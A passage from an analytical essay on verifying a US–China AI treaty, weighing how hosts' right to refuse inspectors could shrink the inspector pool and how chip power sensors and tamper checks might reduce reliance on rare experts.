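The numbers depend on a few assumptions. When refusal is free, each power refuses all of the other's citizens and the ten or twelve third-country nationals it distrusts. When refusal requires listed grounds, each can prove such grounds against only two of those ten or twelve. In the last row, each host clears one in five of the 35 third-country nationals, independently of the other.

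Letting each country refuse any inspector leaves the same 13 people as using only third-country nationals. If both powers would refuse each other's citizens anyway, banning those citizens loses no inspectors and treats both sides equally. Under free refusal, China might accept some Americans while the United States refused every Chinese inspector, and the two would then argue about fairness. But a ban would exclude the rare person from the other side whom a host would trust.

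Inspectors from third countries may not be neutral. Many AI experts outside the United States and China are citizens of American allies or have worked for American companies. China might see a British inspector as little different from an American one, given how closely Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with American labs. An inspector from a country whose AI companies had fallen behind might also be tempted to take a training method home, since her country could gain more from it than a leading power would.

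Limiting refusals to a list of agreed grounds would prevent most of these refusals. Such a list suited New START because the two countries had agreed what inspectors would see. In an AI lab, a host that could refuse only people with a criminal record or a past expulsion would have to show its code to a rival's engineer without either. The United States would also need an exception to its rules on showing controlled technology to Chinese citizens.

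Grounds for refusal that fit AI better might include having worked for a competing lab in the past three years, or ever having worked for a military or intelligence service. A host could check most of this from a CV without revealing any secrets of its own. But recent work at a lab is also what makes somebody a good inspector. If 20 of the 31 people acceptable to both hosts had worked at one within three years, excluding them would leave 11.

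Rival states trust inspection results most easily when they inspect each other, because each government hears from its own people. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on mutual inspection. Besides using it for supervised training runs, they suggest that American and Chinese officials interview researchers and that both countries place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. However, their draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to data centres that matter to national security.

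If the US and China inspected each other's labs, any inspector with a good memory could take secrets straight to the government that most wants them. A country that thought its labs were ahead would expect to give away more than it learned. Inspectors could also exaggerate a violation, and other countries would have no way to tell who was right. Inspections would probably end soon after one side stopped wanting them, as happened under New START.

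Inspectors cleared by the host are the least likely to leak secrets, but their findings convince the fewest people. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, so expecting it to clear seven third-country nationals is optimistic. Labs already choose their own outside evaluators, but no rival government has to rely on what those evaluators find.

Experts cleared by the host might still be useful alongside a foreign team. The team could write questions with short answers, such as whether two runs used the same saved model, and a cleared expert could answer them after reading the code. The rival would have more reason to believe the expert if it chose him at random from a list of 50 on the morning of the inspection, because the host would then need nearly all 50 to be willing to lie.

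### How much refusing a treaty could allow

The best argument for a wide right to refuse inspectors is that the United States and China might both decline to sign an agreement without one. A training method cannot be taken back once an inspector has passed it on, and neither government would want to tell its security services that it had to admit someone they suspected. Governments have often preferred no inspections to unwelcome ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal system for checking compliance. Harack and colleagues say one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry, perhaps including its trade secrets.

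The best argument against it is that a host could empty the pool. In the example, 22 refusals left 13 people, and ten more would leave three, too few for a team of four. A host that chose its refusals carefully would need far fewer. Suppose only six of the 35 third-country nationals could tell from training code whether two runs below the limit were really one run above it. If each host refused a different three of them, each would have refused less than a tenth of the pool, and nobody with that skill could inspect in both countries.

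Without inspectors in the pool, signing a treaty would be pointless. Harack and colleagues point out that states did not agree to the CWC until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. If inspections are too weak to catch cheating, one power might hold its labs back while the other secretly continued, and the honest power could end up worse off than with no treaty.

A government most needs reassurance before it signs a treaty, but the danger that refusals will leave too few inspectors comes later, when a host has something to hide. The treaty could therefore allow many refusals at the start and few afterwards.

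The two governments could agree on a pool of inspectors before the treaty took effect. Each would strike out up to seven of the 35 names without giving reasons, leaving at least 21 people acceptable to both, instead of 13. After that, a host could remove an inspector only on listed grounds. Each government would therefore strike out names before it knew which labs the inspectors would visit or what they would find there.

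The knowledge of inspectors in a pool like this would soon be out of date. An engineer who left a lab in 2026 might not understand the training code of 2029, so new people would have to join every year, and the hosts would need the right to reject a few of them too. A government might also learn from a secret source that an inspector it had accepted was a spy, so each host could be allowed to remove one or two inspectors a year without explanation.

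A cap of seven strikes would not protect the six people who can read training code, since one host could strike all of them. The cap would have to apply to each specialty separately. If each of the two hosts could strike only one of the six, at least four would remain. The governments would then have to agree on who counted as a specialist in what, which could take a long time.

An easier option is for the inspectorate to announce every six months how many people each host has refused in each specialty, so that the other power could see the pool of inspectors shrinking before it ran out. In a specialty with six people, colleagues might guess whom a host had refused, so intelligence sources would be less safe than in a large inspectorate. Publicity also doesn't stop a determined host. Iran's removal of the IAEA's enrichment experts was public in September 2023, but the Board did not call on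 Iran to reverse the decision until June 2024.

A stronger rule would treat a host that accepted fewer than 28 of the 35 inspectors for more than 30 days as having refused inspection altogether. Nobody would have to judge the host's motives or decide whether the number left was "sufficient", as the CWC requires. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a suitable penalty, although they did not write it for this purpose. If the technical body can't be confident about how a data centre is using its chips, the owner must switch them off. Applied here, the penalty would stop a host that refused too many inspectors from using its chips until it accepted more.

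Under the draft, the United States or China could veto a decision of the technical body, so the penalty would have to be automatic. The rival might also abuse the rule by proposing people it knew the host could not accept, so an independent body would have to choose the names and replace anyone the host refused with someone who had the same skills. But if eight people in a pool of 35 really were spies, the host would still have to let one in or break the treaty.

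### Instruments and the people who check them

Machines could do some of the work that makes inspectors dangerous to a host, so that no foreigner would have to read the code. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that measure how much power AI chips use, which would let the rival check whether the declared work accounts for all of that power. Other devices could record samples of the data passing between chips. Secured computers could then rerun random parts of a declared training run to check whether the results are about the same.

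This equipment is not ready. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that, without much more research, states could probably get around both separate devices and security features built into the chips. Using built-in features could also mean replacing the chips already in use, which they estimated would cost $120 billion for 4 million chips at $30,000 each. Harack and colleagues thought governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A treaty signed before then would need the most inspectors in its early years, when the United States and China trusted each other least.

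Somebody would also have to install the instruments. The host would worry that a rival's sensor contained a hidden transmitter or could sabotage its chips, and the rival would worry that the host had tampered with the sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs. The host could scan the devices, take apart a random sample, watch them being made and limit what data they send out. The rival could put tamper-evident seals on them and visit a random sample to check the seals.

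The number of inspectors needed depends on who fits the sensors. Suppose the lab with 100,000 chips needs a sensor on each one, and an inspector can fit 100 a day. That would take 1,000 inspector-days, or about 77 working days for all 13 people in the example. Fitting one sensor to each rack of 72 chips would take 14 inspector-days, but the measurements would be less precise. If the host's technicians fitted the sensors and inspectors only checked them, inspectors would have even less to do. If the host had tampered with one sensor in every hundred, checking 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one tampered sensor.

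The people who did this would need to know about electronics rather than AI. They would learn the layout of a data centre but not how the lab trains its models, so both hosts would have less reason to refuse them. Anybody a host did refuse would be easier to replace, because far more people know about electronics than about AI.

Some of the checking could happen outside both countries. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre on neutral ground, with hardware that both sides have verified, where a state could prove what its own data centre had done without revealing the details. Inspectors from the rival power could work there without entering a lab. However, the neutral country would decide who got a visa, so it too could refuse inspectors.

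Even with instruments, inspections would still need a few rare experts. Sensors in declared data centres can't detect a hidden one, and when power readings don't match the declared work, somebody has to find out why. Hardware security is also hard to judge. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security device with a laptop in 2020. If a treaty relied on sensors, a host that meant to cheat would try to keep out people like that student, who could spot an altered sensor.
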